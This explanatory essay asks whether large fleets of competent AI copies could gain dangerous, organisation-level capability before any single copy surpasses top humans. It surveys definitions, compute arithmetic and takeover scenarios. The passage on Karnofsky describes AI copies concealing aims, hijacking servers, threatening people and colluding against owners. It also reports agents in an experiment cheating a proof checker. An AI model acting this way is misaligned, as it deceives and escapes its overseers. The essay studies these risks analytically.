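# Could AI systems that match whole organisations become dangerous early?

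## What would it mean for one AI system to match a whole organisation?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. People who discuss the dangers of such a system tend to picture a single mind, and the older definitions reinforce this picture. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an early philosophical paper on the subject, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He required it to be an intellect but left open how it would work inside, and allowed that it might be an ensemble of networked computers.

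Unlike a brain, an AI program can be run as many copies at once, and on fast hardware each copy may work faster than a person. Given enough computers, a company whose best program is about as good as a competent engineer therefore has the equivalent of thousands of competent engineers. Together they might do the work of a large firm or a government laboratory, even though none of them is cleverer than a skilled human. Some researchers suspect that such systems could become dangerous sooner than expected by people who are waiting for a single brilliant AI. Others think that a crowd of middling agents adds little. The two camps can easily misunderstand each other because "one system", "match", "dangerous" and "early" each have more than one meaning.

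### What counts as one system

A large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a set of billions of numbers called parameters. Developers adjust these numbers until the model predicts text well, then train it further on tasks such as writing code. The parameters normally stay fixed after training ends. The model does nothing until an operator loads it onto chips and gives it something to work on.

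A copy is one running instance of the model, with its own working context, meaning the instructions, documents and notes available to that instance and not to the others. Copies of one model have the same knowledge and weaknesses, but none has any information about what the others are doing unless somebody passes it on. (Many copies usually share one set of parameters in memory, so the number of copies refers to separate streams of work, not duplicate files.) An agent is a copy that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. It might search through a program, edit a file, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Several agents that divide one task between them form an agent team, which some writers call a swarm. A fleet is every copy that one operator runs at a given time, whether or not the copies work together. A fleet is therefore not necessarily an organisation, since a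 chatbot company's copies may be helping different people with unrelated tasks such as homework and cover letters.

Copying an AI can reproduce what it has learned on the job as well as its general ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, points out that an operator can duplicate a running program's memory state as well as its code. If one agent has spent a week learning to use an unfamiliar piece of software, the operator can start a hundred more from that point, halt them when the work runs out, and resume them later. A human firm has to train each recruit separately and loses what they know when they leave.

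When somebody reports that "the system" can do a certain job, they might mean the model, one agent, a team or the fleet. A team might be able to do a month's work for fifty engineers even if none of its agents could do so alone. Similarly, the claim that the system is no cleverer than a good graduate may be true of each agent but badly misleading about the team. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, handles this ambiguity through its definition of superintelligence. It allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances acting in parallel, and sets the bar so high that it doesn't need to specify where the individual stops and the collective begins.

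*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) asks when a group of agents counts as a single agent. People already talk about groups this way when they say that a country wants something or a company pursues a strategy. The paper also notes a more radical view, that an individual mind is itself a collection of smaller agents, so no level of description takes priority over the others. The practical worry is that several simple AI systems might form, without anyone intending it, a "super-agent" with abilities and goals that none of them has individually.

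Whether a number of copies amounts to more than a number of copies is easier to pin down. *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents, gives a formal criterion. Write fᵢ(x) for what agent i produces when it works alone on task x, and write g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) for what the group of n agents produces, where I stands for the structure of their interaction (roughly, who reads whose work). The group shows collective intelligence when

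g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x),

that is, when the group's result is better than the best result any member would have reached alone. Adding members does not guarantee this, and neither does improving them. If the agents never read each other's output, then n agents are just n separate agents, however able each one is.

The criterion is good, but it needs two adjustments before it can be used to compare AI systems with organisations. *Superminds Test* requires the group to beat its best member without any hierarchy or protocol set in advance. That condition suits the study of spontaneous societies, but it would disqualify almost every company. The criterion also ignores the simpler benefit of having more attempts. Suppose an operator gives a hard theorem to a thousand copies that cannot communicate with each other, and one of them finds a proof. The group has only matched its best member, so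 it fails the criterion, even though the operator now has a proof that one copy, run once, would probably not have found.

### Speed, numbers and depth

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence, collective superintelligence and quality superintelligence. A fleet of ordinary copies could plausibly have some of these but not others.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) repeats Bostrom's example of a detailed computer simulation of a human brain running at ten thousand times the biological rate, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that rate equal forty thousand hours of human thought, or about four and a half years without sleep. The disadvantage is that the outside world does not speed up too, so anything such a mind had to wait for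 would seem to take far longer. A dropped teacup, for example, would seem to take hours to reach the carpet.

*Collective superintelligence*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines the term as a system of many lesser intellects that together vastly outperform every present-day cognitive system across a wide range of general fields. An example would be ten million AI copies, each about as able as a good laboratory scientist, organised well enough to do a generation's worth of drug research in a year. Bostrom compares this form with the groups that exist now, though he grants that present-day humanity might come close to qualifying if the baseline were the Pleistocene.

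Quality superintelligence is the hardest of the forms to describe. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The standard analogy is with other animals. A troop of chimpanzees will not produce algebra, even with more members and more time. A quality superintelligence would surpass us somewhat as we surpass chimpanzees. An example would be a system that arrived at a physical theory that no human physicist, or committee of physicists, could have reached.

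These forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading-group commentary on Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Extra people help when a task can be split into parts and done in parallel, but even then they must put effort into communicating. *Superintelligence 5* infers that a fast mind could do anything a comparable collective could, at least as well. Its one reservation is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could also try different approaches one after another. Bostrom adds that each form might in time build the others, so they have the same "indirect reach" even where their direct abilities differ.

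An ordinary corporation already has collective ability. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. Both jobs are far beyond any individual, but they can be divided into tasks that one person can do. Groups can pool judgment as well as labour. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* mentions crowds whose combined estimates are good, trivia teams that adopt whichever answer the members find most credible, and markets, which combine information from many people. A corporation is still not a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since he reserves the term for systems far more powerful than any existing human group.

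Having more people does not always make an organisation faster. A company cannot write an operating system in one minute, however many programmers it employs, and no committee plays great chess at a second per move. Bostrom made a similar point in 1998, when he denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences. He argued that they do worse than one brain at many things, and that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a thief taking chewing gum from a branch of Target, the American retailer. An employee can respond as quickly as anyone else would, but the employee is acting as an individual. Any intelligence the company as a whole applied to theft went into procedures that its managers worked out over months or years beforehand.

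A corporation does not have quality superintelligence either. AISafety.info gives the example of general relativity, which Einstein invented but ten thousand average physicists probably would not have. The example is persuasive, but we cannot test it, and a reader commenting on the article disputes the general lesson. The commenter sees no reason why a sufficiently clever arrangement of human-level minds could not imitate a deeper mind, or even a faster one, and so distinguishes "parallel" systems, which only have many workers, from "collective" ones, which also organise their work. Nobody knows how well a collective system could imitate a deeper or faster mind.

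An AI fleet would differ from a corporation in more than its staff. If its copies run fast, they might hold the real-time conversation that Bostrom found missing. The fleet would then combine collective ability with some speed, but have no more depth than its individual members. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that groups of agents divide labour, follow routines and produce joint results much as human organisations do, but rely on shared context, protocols, memory and checking rather than motivation, identity and trust. The paper therefore warns managers against importing familiar organisation charts.

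### Two yardsticks for a group

To check whether an AI system matches an organisation, we need to know which organisation is meant and how much time that organisation gets.

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) proposes a notation for comparing AI systems with people, starting with individuals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system as capable as one human across most cognitive tasks. Ngo objects that this treats a long continuum as a single threshold. He instead defines a t-AGI as a system that does better at most cognitive tasks than most human experts would if each had time t for the task. A one-second AGI would recognise objects and answer trivia, while a one-hour AGI would sit exams, write short articles and give legal opinions. A one-month AGI would found a start-up or write a new operating system. A one-year AGI would beat people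 at basically everything, because longer projects nearly always break down into shorter ones.

He then extends the idea to groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n humans who work together for time t.

To count as a (1 month, 100)-AGI, where t is one month and n is a hundred, a system would have to find the security flaws in a large operating system better than any hundred people could in a month, even if they were the best security engineers alive. It would also have to outperform any hundred people working for a month on most other cognitive tasks. The humans would put in a hundred person-months, a little over eight years of labour. One expert working alone for a hundred months would put in the same amount, but beating that expert is a different achievement, because a team can give each part of the operating system to a different specialist, while a lone expert can keep the whole system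 in mind for eight years. Ngo's two variables distinguish these cases, which a count of working hours alone would not.

Ngo deliberately leaves the number of AI copies and how long they run out of the notation. In the discussion under his post, he explains that he is comparing what an AI can do in any amount of time with what humans can do in a limited time. A (1 month, 100)-AGI might be ten thousand slow copies or a single very fast one. It might even take a year to do the month's work, in which case it would match the organisation's ability but not its speed.

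A commenter on the post raised a more serious difficulty: the length of a task is a poor guide to what it requires. Summarising a ten-thousand-page book takes a person about a month, and so does working out the design of a new type of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The commenter expected AI to manage the summary soon but thought that language models might never manage the lidar, because the engineer spends the month developing connected new concepts that appear nowhere on the internet. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, though he expected the gaps to be shorter than the commenter did, and thought that a really good summary involved more concept-building than it seemed to. The same difficulty applies to groups, since a hundred people checking a hundred separate components have the same value of n as a hundred people struggling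 with one conceptual problem.

Google DeepMind sets a single, very high threshold, artificial superintelligence (ASI), which Genewein and colleagues define as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. They use AGI for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and add that the first such system will already be superhuman at many of them. To illustrate ASI, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, working on one problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

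They restrict the imaginary experts to the technology and textbooks of 2010 because experts with modern equipment could in principle spend the ten years building a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem. In that case, no system could ever count as better than the group.

In Ngo's notation this is roughly (10 years, 30,000), or 300,000 person-years of expert work on one question, with the experts using old tools and the machine given one year. Ngo usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity working together for a year. Measured in person-years, his standard is more than twenty thousand times higher, though most of those eight billion people are not experts on the question.

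In DeepMind's definition, Genewein and colleagues use "collective" to mean the best that a large group could achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". The group includes exceptional people like Einstein, so a system that only matched ten thousand average physicists would fall short. A fleet of AI systems could therefore match a big company at its everyday work and still be far from superintelligence in this sense.

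A weaker term, group-level capability, is useful for the middle ground. It means the ability to do what a large, well-organised group of human experts can do, however the system is built. The system only has to match the group, not surpass it, and it may do so in one field, such as software security, but not in others. Genewein and colleagues allow for something similar when they say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would lie between their AGI and their ASI.

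### "Dangerous" and "early"

A dangerous capability is an ability that would let an AI system, or someone using it, cause harm on a very large scale. Examples include designing a pathogen that could start a pandemic and disabling the computer networks that a country's hospitals and power stations depend on. Writing a convincing scam email would not count, although running millions of coordinated scams might. The definition covers what a system can do, regardless of what it is inclined to do, so a perfectly obedient system has a dangerous capability if a malicious person could use it to cause such harm.

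An ability that makes an AI system dangerous can often be used for defence too. Genewein and colleagues mention work by OpenAI in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Flaws of this type let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it, so an attacker could exploit the same findings. A team of AI agents may also have a dangerous capability that none of its members has. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* cites research on how agents might combine individually harmless abilities to get round safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.

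The word "early" needs a point of comparison. Suppose in March of some future year a fleet becomes able to break into well-defended networks as effectively as a government cyber unit of a thousand people.

"Early" may mean before any single copy surpasses the best humans. If a fleet of copies matches a whole hacking organisation two years before any single copy outdoes the best human hackers, the fleet's capability is early by two years. The comparison has to concern the skills that the harm requires. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but this doesn't show that AI can outdo the best hackers.

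By "early", people may also mean that the danger arrives before forecasts or tests based on a single copy would reveal it. A common measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the capability arrives in March, but forecasters extending a curve of what one agent can do expected it three years later, or testers who examined one agent in February found nothing alarming, then it is early relative to the warning. A better test would remove this kind of earliness without changing when the capability arrives.

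The last meaning of "early" is that the capability arrives before defences are ready. Suppose the hospitals and power companies need until the following autumn to replace their vulnerable software. Then March is too early for them, regardless of what forecasters predicted or how capable the individual copies are. The gap can also shrink, because defenders with fleets of their own might finish by June, and an operator who delays release gives them more time.

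A capability can arrive early in one of these senses but not in the others. A fleet of copies might acquire it long before any single copy is brilliant, but in the month forecasters predicted and after every network has been secured. Or a single copy might surpass the best human experts before testers expected it and before hospitals or anyone else had prepared, without any group being involved.

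## Why might danger arrive before any single copy outperforms the best humans?

Armies, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories can do enormous harm, although most of the people who work in them are competent rather than brilliant. If an AI developer could assemble a similar workforce out of copies of one model, it might have a dangerous capability well before it had a model that outthinks the best human experts. Several writers have made versions of this argument. In its general form it has five premises:

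1. Once a developer has trained a model about as able as a competent professional, it can run a very large number of copies at once.
2. Each copy works at least as fast as a person, and perhaps much faster.
3. The copies can divide a large job between them without losing most of the benefit to coordination costs, meaning the effort a group spends on communicating, merging and correcting.
4. Some dangerous capabilities require only a large amount of competent work, and nobody better than the best humans.
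5. Developers will have models of this competent sort for some time before they have models that outperform the best humans at the skills in question.

If all five are true, a fleet can become dangerous while each of its copies is still no match for the best people.

The premises about numbers, speed and teamwork are empirical. They depend on chips, electricity, software and how models behave in groups, and they could hold for one model but not the next. The premise that competent work is enough is partly conceptual. To assess it, we first have to work out what a given harm consists of, that is, whether someone could split the project into pieces that a competent person could finish, and whether anyone could tell that each piece was right. We can then ask empirically whether disabling a power grid is a project of this kind.

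The last premise is open to doubt, although it seems obvious because people become competent before they become brilliant. AI abilities develop unevenly, and a model might go from mediocre to superhuman in a particular skill within one or two releases. There would then be hardly any time in which the group was dangerous but its members were not yet superhuman.

A little notation shows where people disagree. Let q stand for how able each copy is at the skills that some harm requires (a simplification, since nobody can really put those skills on one scale). Let q*(n) be the lowest value of q at which n copies working together could bring the harm about, and let h be the ability of the best human. Extra copies cannot raise q*(n), because the operator can always leave them idle. If the operator can run N copies, the danger arrives before any copy outperforms the best humans when

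q*(N) < h.

People who expect an early danger think q*(n) falls a long way as n grows. People who think extra copies add little believe it hardly falls, so each of a million copies would have to be almost as able as a single copy would need to be to cause the harm alone. The inequality can also hold for a harm that one ordinary expert could cause unaided, because q*(1) is already below h. The danger then comes early even with only one copy.

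### Hundreds of millions of remote workers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a detailed version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He considers only whether AI systems could defeat humanity, meaning kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and not whether they would ever want to. He thinks the danger remains even if the systems lack what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers", such as an ability to plan a takeover that no human could detect. Earlier writers had mostly relied on such powers in their arguments.

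In Karnofsky's scenario, around 2036 somebody develops an AI system that can do more or less anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training the system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, and once training ends, the developer can use the same computing power to run many copies. If training took C units of computation and one copy uses r units in a year, the developer can run C/r copies for a year. Using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that this would be several hundred million copies. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, more than a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

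He suggests that the number of copies could grow from this starting point. The copies would have the skills of scientists, software engineers and financial traders, so they could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Their population might then reach billions, with an economy of their own at least as large as the human one.

Karnofsky's scenario depends heavily on teamwork and little on speed. He assumes the teamwork, asking the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans consistently build AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them. To show that competent work would be enough, he imagines another planet with a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them, even though they could not touch anything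 on Earth.

The analogy fairly answers the objection that software has no hands, since people can hire others, run businesses and operate machinery from a distance. It is weaker as an argument about numbers, because the people on the other planet are about as numerous as we are, while the first few hundred million copies would be a small minority. The scenario therefore depends on later growth in the number of copies, during which humans could notice what was happening and switch off the servers.

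Karnofsky accepts that an off switch would hinder the AI systems, but he doubts it would stop them. They could look for a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers safely, and might persuade, pay or threaten people to rent it for them. Or they might exploit security flaws in a company's servers, so that its managers saw a profitable business while the copies did something else. He argues that even if many companies and governments had their own AI, this would not help if the systems sided with one another instead of with their owners. He expects some warning signs, but points out that in revolutions people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

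These replies require the copies to do far more than divide up a job. The copies would have to share an aim and conceal it, and none of them could give it away. Some evidence suggests that agents do not always cooperate like this. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread. But several other agents, without being told to, pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. This was one experiment, and it does not show what more capable copies would do, but it makes a plan that needs every copy to keep a secret look fragile.

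A fleet of AI copies could be dangerous without being secretive or disloyal, because a government or criminal group that ran it could order every copy to do harm. The fleet also would not have to be capable of defeating all of humanity, so a smaller version of Karnofsky's scenario could succeed even if the full one failed. *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response on the EA Forum by a self-described non-specialist, calls his conclusion plausible but questions whether it depends on such large numbers of copies. If fewer copies would be enough, a shortage of computers would give less protection than the scenario suggests.

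### Geniuses and ordinary staff

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a more capable workforce, which he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He repeats the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). The model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks, using anything a person can use through a computer. The developer could reuse its training hardware to run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow laboratory equipment and other outside systems might delay them. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, and some groups might get extra training for particular jobs.

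He then asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state in about 2027, when a country of 50 million such geniuses appears. (The essay describes AI systems as hundreds of times faster than humans, but has the country take only ten mental actions for each of ours.) The adviser would have to consider whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists might use some of its people, and whether a dictator might control it. Even if the country was peaceful, it could cause mass unemployment. Amodei thinks it would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to.

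His scenario cannot show that danger would arrive before any copy outperforms the best humans, because each of his copies already does. Someone who believes that only individual ability matters could accept all of it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) has a similar limitation. It argues that people struggle to act in very large groups and can succumb to groupthink, and that AI systems could form better collectives, but it also predicts that each AI system could far surpass human abilities.

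Amodei's version does support the part of the argument about numbers and speed. The hardware that trained a model can run a great many copies of it, whether they are geniuses or reliable employees. If his millions of fast copies were as capable as competent graduates rather than Nobel laureates, the adviser would still face a very large and fast workforce. How worried the adviser should be would then depend on whether competent work is enough to cause the harms they have in mind. Amodei doesn't argue that it is, since he doesn't need to.

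Genewein and colleagues start with much less able copies, since their AGI is only about as capable as the median person. They imagine millions or billions of these systems, each running orders of magnitude faster because it has more computing power and uses it better. They write that it "seems hard to argue" that this would not be the step from AGI to superintelligence, even if no individual system exceeded human level. They suggest that the main uncertainty may be whether anyone could keep expanding the supply of chips, energy and money for long enough.

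This is a bold claim, since superintelligence as they define it has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts at virtually everything. A hospital could not replace its surgeons with a thousand people of median ability, and it is not obvious that a million would do better. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious later in the same report, where they leave open whether groups of agents could handle most research and development problems or only a fairly narrow set. They also leave open how much a group gains when all its members run on the same model. Their claim is best read as a strong intuition about very large numbers of agents, which the answers to these questions could overturn.

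In another possible case, individual AI ability stops improving near human level while effective compute (computing power adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency) keeps growing. Within a few years, operators might still be able to run millions of copies. No single copy would ever outperform the best humans, so any danger that required more than human ability would have to come from copies acting together.

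*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives reasons why an AI system that learned only by imitating people might still exceed them. Developers train such systems on almost all sources of written text, so the systems do not imitate any particular individual. A computer can also search through possibilities on a scale that people cannot, as the Go program AlphaGo did. Millions of copies could exchange information much faster than people can speak or write. The paper concludes that self-replication alone may be enough for an imitator to exceed human capabilities.

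*The IABIED statement is not literally true* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same idea. "IABIED" is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. The essay describes a hypothetical AI system about as smart, and as good at working together, as the writer's friends. Billions of copies running at a hundred times human speed would soon surpass humanity in economic, scientific and military ability, and would together count as a superintelligence. But individual copies would still be safe to study. If so, an operator could learn a good deal about them before deciding how many to run, which is not possible when the first dangerous system is a single superhuman mind.

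### A network more general than its members

All these versions begin with a model that can do most of what a competent person can. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, drops that requirement. It argues that general ability might first appear in a network of agents that individually lack it, and calls this patchwork AGI.

The argument starts from the premise that AI skills are uneven. A model may reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Agents also have different gaps because they have different tools and scaffolding, the software that guides a model through the steps of a task. A network of agents could send each piece of work to the agent best at it. If no agent could do a piece, the network could break it down further or have several agents attempt it together.

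Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. Agent A, which organises the work, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C specialises in reading documents and extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D can run code, so it analyses the trends using these figures and the market news. Agent A then combines everything into a summary. Together, the four agents can produce a financial analysis that none of them could have produced alone.

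The example explains the mechanism well, but it is weak evidence for the hypothesis. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter could write the same report. Agents B, C and D need one another only because somebody gave each one a single tool. To show that a network is more general than its members, we would want to see it succeed at tasks that the members fail even with all the tools. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar test, in which a patchwork AGI would routinely solve problems that no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects to count as general intelligence.

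Tomašev and colleagues have better arguments for why such networks might form. The most capable models cost too much for most everyday jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that directs work between them. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent already let agents connect to tools and to one another. The network might become more capable gradually as people add agents, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks. It might not need a central organiser if agents could find each other and buy skills directly. Tomašev and colleagues expect the pace to depend on economics as well as technology. If companies find agents expensive and awkward to install, the network will stay sparse for longer.

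Some members of the network could be human. A group of agents might choose the objective and do all the planning, but pay a chemist to carry out one procedure or a courier to move a parcel. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

A network of this kind depends more on variety than on numbers, because a million copies of one model cannot cover for each other's gaps as Agents A to D do. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that one person can learn only a small fraction of all subjects and cannot simply transfer a skill to someone else, whereas an AI system could in principle combine every ability that any AI or human has. The paper predicts that such a system would outperform any individual on average, though perhaps not humanity as a whole.

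The patchwork AGI hypothesis is stronger than Karnofsky's in one respect, because it requires less of each agent. But a network with the general ability of one human would not necessarily be dangerous, since hardly any humans could start a pandemic or shut down a country's hospitals. Somebody would still have to run the network many times over, run it at great speed, or give it unusual expertise in a dangerous field. If the hypothesis is right, the rest of the argument could apply before any developer had trained a generally competent model, and possibly without anyone noticing, since no company would have built the network as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues see one advantage for regulators, who might find it easier to watch and restrict the transactions between agents than to understand the inside of a single powerful model.

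### Ten thousand average physicists

The most serious objection to this argument is that large numbers of people often can't replace one exceptional person. Ten thousand average physicists might never have found general relativity. If dangerous capabilities are like that, many competent copies working together will not have them, and the danger will not arrive until individual systems are more capable.

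Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar objection in 2025 to talk of data centres full of geniuses. He argued that an "Einstein in a data center" would have to know all the answers and also ask questions that nobody else had thought of or dared to ask. Special relativity, for instance, began by assuming that the speed of light is the same for every observer, which contradicted common sense. If a model tends to accept what textbooks say, running it a million times may just produce restatements of them.

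*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, expects large numbers of AI researchers to transform science, but it also infers that a developer will often gain far more from making its AI systems smarter than from doubling how many it runs. Its evidence is that in some fields, the best human researchers achieve hundreds of times as much as their colleagues, although their brains are not much larger and they have not spent much longer in education.

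Large numbers may still make up for lower individual ability. Suppose one researcher produces three hundred times as much as a typical colleague. Three hundred typical colleagues could match that if the extra output consists of ordinary results, but even three million could not if it consists of a few ideas they would never have had. We can't tell which is the case from productivity figures alone. *In your view, who would contribute more to science*, a forum discussion that compares 1,000 Einsteins with 10,000 average scientists, doesn't settle it either. One participant calls the other's estimates "vibe numbers", which is a reasonable description of the evidence on both sides.

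Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, has proposed a reason why AI systems in particular might lack this kind of originality, which Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Present models learn mainly from what people have written, so they receive concepts such as "force" ready-made. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover fundamentally new concepts, because something must first experience the physical world and connect it with symbols. If he is right, each copy might remain near human level, with superhuman speed and memory but no ability to go beyond our existing ideas.

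To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models receive, but with only pre-Newtonian science in it. They think it very unlikely that the model would develop general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on.

That seems right, but no human made the leap in one step either. Physicists did experiments and invented new mathematics for more than two centuries between Newton's theory of gravitation and Einstein's. A fairer comparison would let generations of copies build on each other's work and test their ideas in a laboratory. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more reasonable test, which asks whether an AI system could find general relativity with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. He thought that systems at the time clearly could not.

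Genewein and colleagues suggest that a large collective might still become superintelligent even if the barrier limits every member. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, which requires a superintelligence to outdo the most gifted member of a large human group. Over ten years, tens of thousands of human experts would sometimes develop a fundamentally new concept. If no copy can do that, it is unclear how adding copies would help, unless new concepts can emerge from their interaction. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that such a collective could match large organisations at work that uses existing concepts.

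Copies that never create a new field of ideas might still produce results that have eluded specialists. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field of ideas, and creating a new one. Genewein and colleagues place most AI achievements so far in the first two categories, including AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol and the automated proof of new theorems. They also list an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an AI system generated in a single batch. One of Wolf's own examples also supports this point. Biologists knew CRISPR as part of a bacterial immune system before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. The idea won them a Nobel Prize, but it put a known mechanism to a new use, which is closer to combining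 ideas than to inventing a new framework.

Even so, the best reply to the objection is that many harms require no new ideas. *Human ≠ AGI* concludes that superiority in a few strategic domains is enough to make an AI system dangerous, even if it is not general. An attacker who wants to break into ten thousand companies can look for types of security flaw that experts have understood for decades. The attacker does not have to discover something nobody knew, as Einstein did, but does have to read enough software to find many of these flaws before the defenders do.

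The reply has limits. A project may be almost entirely routine and still contain one step that only a few exceptional people can do, perhaps because it involves judgement that nobody has written down. Extra copies will not help with that step, which holds up the whole project. If defenders also have large numbers of competent copies, an attacker may need better ones to get past them. The reply also gives no reason to expect early danger from weapons that depend on undiscovered science. It supports the premise that competent work is enough for harms that use known methods, have steps that competent people can check, and have no exceptionally difficult part.

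### Whether AI needs a civilisation

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the quality of each AI copy matters more than the number of copies, but they also expect large numbers to follow almost at once. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on their book's website, they argue that an AI system would not necessarily need a civilisation to take over the world, as humans did, because it could be dramatically more capable than any human. They doubt that one copy will ever be much like one person, so they put little weight on comparing the number of copies with a country's population.

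Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation's worth of copies would be easy to obtain. With computers, the hard part is usually getting them to do something at all. Only the most expensive machines could once recognise speech or draw three-dimensional graphics in real time, but this lasted only a few years. A new human takes decades to raise and educate, whereas an operator can copy a trained model as soon as there is hardware to run it. They therefore expect little delay between AI becoming capable enough for a million copies to take over and a million copies existing.

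The copies could use the computers, industrial machines and DNA synthesis laboratories that humans have already built, and replace them later, so they would not have to build factories and power stations from scratch.

In the notation above, this means that N will already be large when the copies become able enough for N of them to be dangerous. This argument concerns how quickly copies become available, and it doesn't show that q*(N) is below h. Still, people who think that danger requires a group can't count on a long period in which only a few capable copies exist. The main exception would be a model so expensive to run that even a large company could afford only a handful of copies. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that more advanced systems will each need much more computing power, which would slow the growth in the number of the most capable copies.

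Yudkowsky has also taken seriously the danger from many copies of a human mind. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* reports his view that emulations of geniuses, meaning detailed computer simulations of their brains, could "very likely" experiment on themselves until they were able to keep improving their own intelligence. The post adds that emulations could run many fast copies of themselves, which might coordinate extraordinarily well because they would have the same values. Its writer guesses that if developers could make models smarter only by making them bigger, and this was fairly slow, even roughly human-level models could kill everyone before developers managed to train much smarter ones.

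"Human-level" covers a wide range in these arguments. Genewein and colleagues begin with the median person, Karnofsky with the skills of highly paid professionals, and Yudkowsky with geniuses. Someone could reasonably think that a million copies of a genius would be dangerous, that a million good engineers would be dangerous only in a few fields, and that a million people of median ability would mostly get in each other's way.

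It also matters how long the copies would stay within that range. If individual ability stalled there, a fleet might be dangerous for years without containing a superhuman copy. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that developers can use better training to run fewer, smarter copies instead of more copies of the same ability, and that practical applications tend to use models near the frontier. A company running a million copies with the ability of competent engineers would probably put many of them to work on the next model. If that model surpassed the best human engineers after six months, the fleet would have become dangerous at most six months before then.

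## How many copies could run at once, and how fast?

The number of copies a developer could run at once depends on how much computing power it has and how much each copy needs. Developers do not usually publish these figures, but we can roughly estimate the number of copies from how they train language models, because training a model and running it involve much the same arithmetic.

### From training a model to running copies

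A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One token is about three-quarters of an English word on average. To generate a token, a computer performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of the model's N parameters, so about 2N in all. In training, it makes a prediction in the same way, then does about twice as much arithmetic again to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens of training text. (Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, in which case N counts only the active ones.)

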